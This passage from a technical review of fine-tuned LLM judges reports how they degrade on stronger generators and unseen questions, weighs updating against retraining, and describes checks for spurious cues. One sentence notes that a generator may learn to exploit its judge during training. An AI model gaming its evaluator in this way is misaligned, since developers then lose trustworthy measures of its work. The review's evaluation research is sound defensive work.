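| Mistral 24B | 40.8% / 38.0% | 71.4% / 65.2% | 68.5% / 71.1% |

Judges trained on the weaker generators' answers did worse on the stronger generators' answers. The drop was 3.2 to 6.2 points in the table and 0.9 to 6.2 points across all three methods. The researchers conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so much of the drop probably occurs because stronger models' errors are harder to reject.

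Retraining gives a cleaner measure of how much outdated data hurts a judge's performance. Judges trained from scratch on the stronger generators' answers beat judges trained on the weaker generators' answers by 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points when both judged answers from the stronger generators. The gain was 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO alone, but only 0.3 to 2.0 points with imitation alone.

Judges transferred more easily from newer, stronger generators to older, weaker ones than the other way around. On the weaker generators' answers, judges trained on the stronger generators' answers scored at most 3.3 points below judges trained on the weaker ones, and sometimes scored up to 2.1 points higher. A developer who can train only one judge is therefore better off using answers from the newest generators.

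New questions caused the largest loss. Mistral 24B, trained on the stronger generators with the combined method, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to its training questions but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. The other judges trained this way lost 4.7 to 6.4 points. Untrained judges' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most 2 points, so the new questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably memorized some of the solutions, which makes wrong answers to familiar questions easy to recognize.

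These effects were all smaller on the exam questions that *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* adds. Moving to stronger generators lowered performance by 0.1 to 1.8 points, new questions lowered it by 1.2 to 4.5, and retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4.

### Updating a judge instead of retraining it

Continual learning takes the old judge and trains it further on new answers. The researchers tried this with DPO on the mathematics problems, giving each judge one more pass over the data instead of the three passes used for training from scratch. These are strict scores on the stronger generators' answers:

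| Judge | Old judge | Old judge, updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Updating the judge recovered 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining it from scratch recovered 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4, so the retrained judges are still about 4 points ahead. The paper takes the small gains from updating as a sign that retraining has lost its advantage, but those gains measure how much the updated judge improved on the old one.

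The updates used a setting that kept each judge close to its earlier behavior. A looser setting raised Llama's gain to 4.5 points but left the other two judges worse than before. The tighter setting preserved old skills, with no judge losing more than 1.8 points on the weaker generators' answers. A longer update might recover more.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) updates a judge continuously while its generator learns, and includes the generator's past outputs in the judge's training data so that the judge doesn't forget them. The judge's accuracy on those old outputs stayed high, but its accuracy on current ones repeatedly fell and recovered. A high score on a stored test set can therefore hide a current weakness. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise warns that agreement with a fixed dataset doesn't show that a judge will be reliable on what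 a generator writes later in training, when the generator may have learned to exploit the judge.

### Small judges of stronger generators

In an early test on JudgeBench's pairs of answers from GPT-4o, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, while the general Llama model of that size scored 40.9%. Tan and colleagues took this as evidence that a weak model can be trained to judge a stronger one.

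The two scores aren't comparable, though, because only Llama had to be right in both orders. Ignoring ties, a judge that is right in both orders on 40.9% of pairs and contradicts itself on 40% has an average accuracy of 61%, almost the same as the reward model's. A fairer comparison is with the Skywork 8B judge that writes its verdicts, which still beat Llama by 12.5 points when both had to be right in both orders.

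The prompt and the treatment of ties also affect a judge's score. The same untrained Llama model scored 40.9% in Tan and colleagues' test but 32.3% when Whitehouse and colleagues measured it. The 8B judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained scored 42.0%, which is 9.7 points above their own figure for the untrained model but only 1.1 points above Tan and colleagues' figure.

The shelf-life study offers stronger evidence. Ministral 8B solved only 26% of the mathematics problems itself, yet training raised its strict score on the stronger generators' answers from 29.1% to 60.9%. Part of this gain may come from greater consistency, but consistency alone would raise a strict score only to 50%, so the judge must have some ability to recognize right answers.

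A small judge can therefore give useful verdicts on a stronger generator's answers, at least for the kind of question it trained on. Larger judges are still better. Mistral 24B scored 10 points higher than Ministral after the same training, and the best reasoning judges of 2026 have strict scores of about 93% on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0% for the trained 70B judge. Small judges make the most sense where a larger model is too expensive, or where the judge can rely on a reference answer or a test.

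### Testing on rivals built another way

If the training and test rivals come from the same method, a judge can score well by recognizing signs of that method, such as a number that doesn't fit its sentence. Testing the judge on rivals from another method avoids this problem. Training on logic chains raised the F1 score of Chi and Wang's Llama judge from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions. Some of what the judge learned carried over, but the score is too low for practical use. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a related failure, in which small models trained to notice and fix inserted errors didn't learn to correct their own.

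A developer who trains a judge on inserted errors could also test it on a generator's natural mistakes, and vice versa. Both test sets should use new questions, because familiar ones inflate the score. One set may be harder than the other, so the judge needs testing before and after training. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 85% on inserted errors but only from 60% to 63% on natural ones, most of what the judge learned is specific to inserted errors. With 400 pairs per set, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 6 points, so the 3-point gain could be chance.

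Two checks that take less work can find the marks directly. The first is to train a simple classifier on length and formatting alone, as Curci and colleagues did with formatting, and see whether it can pick the right answers on questions it hasn't seen. If it does clearly better than 50%, the pairs need rebuilding before any judge trains on them. The second check borrows the unrelated questions from Srivastava and colleagues. The developer replaces the question in each test pair with an unrelated one and shows the pairs to the trained judge. A judge that still favors the originally correct answer in most pairs is responding to something other than whether the answer fits the question. That may be a legitimate clue, such as a visible slip in arithmetic, so the developer should read a sample of these pairs before blaming the training data.
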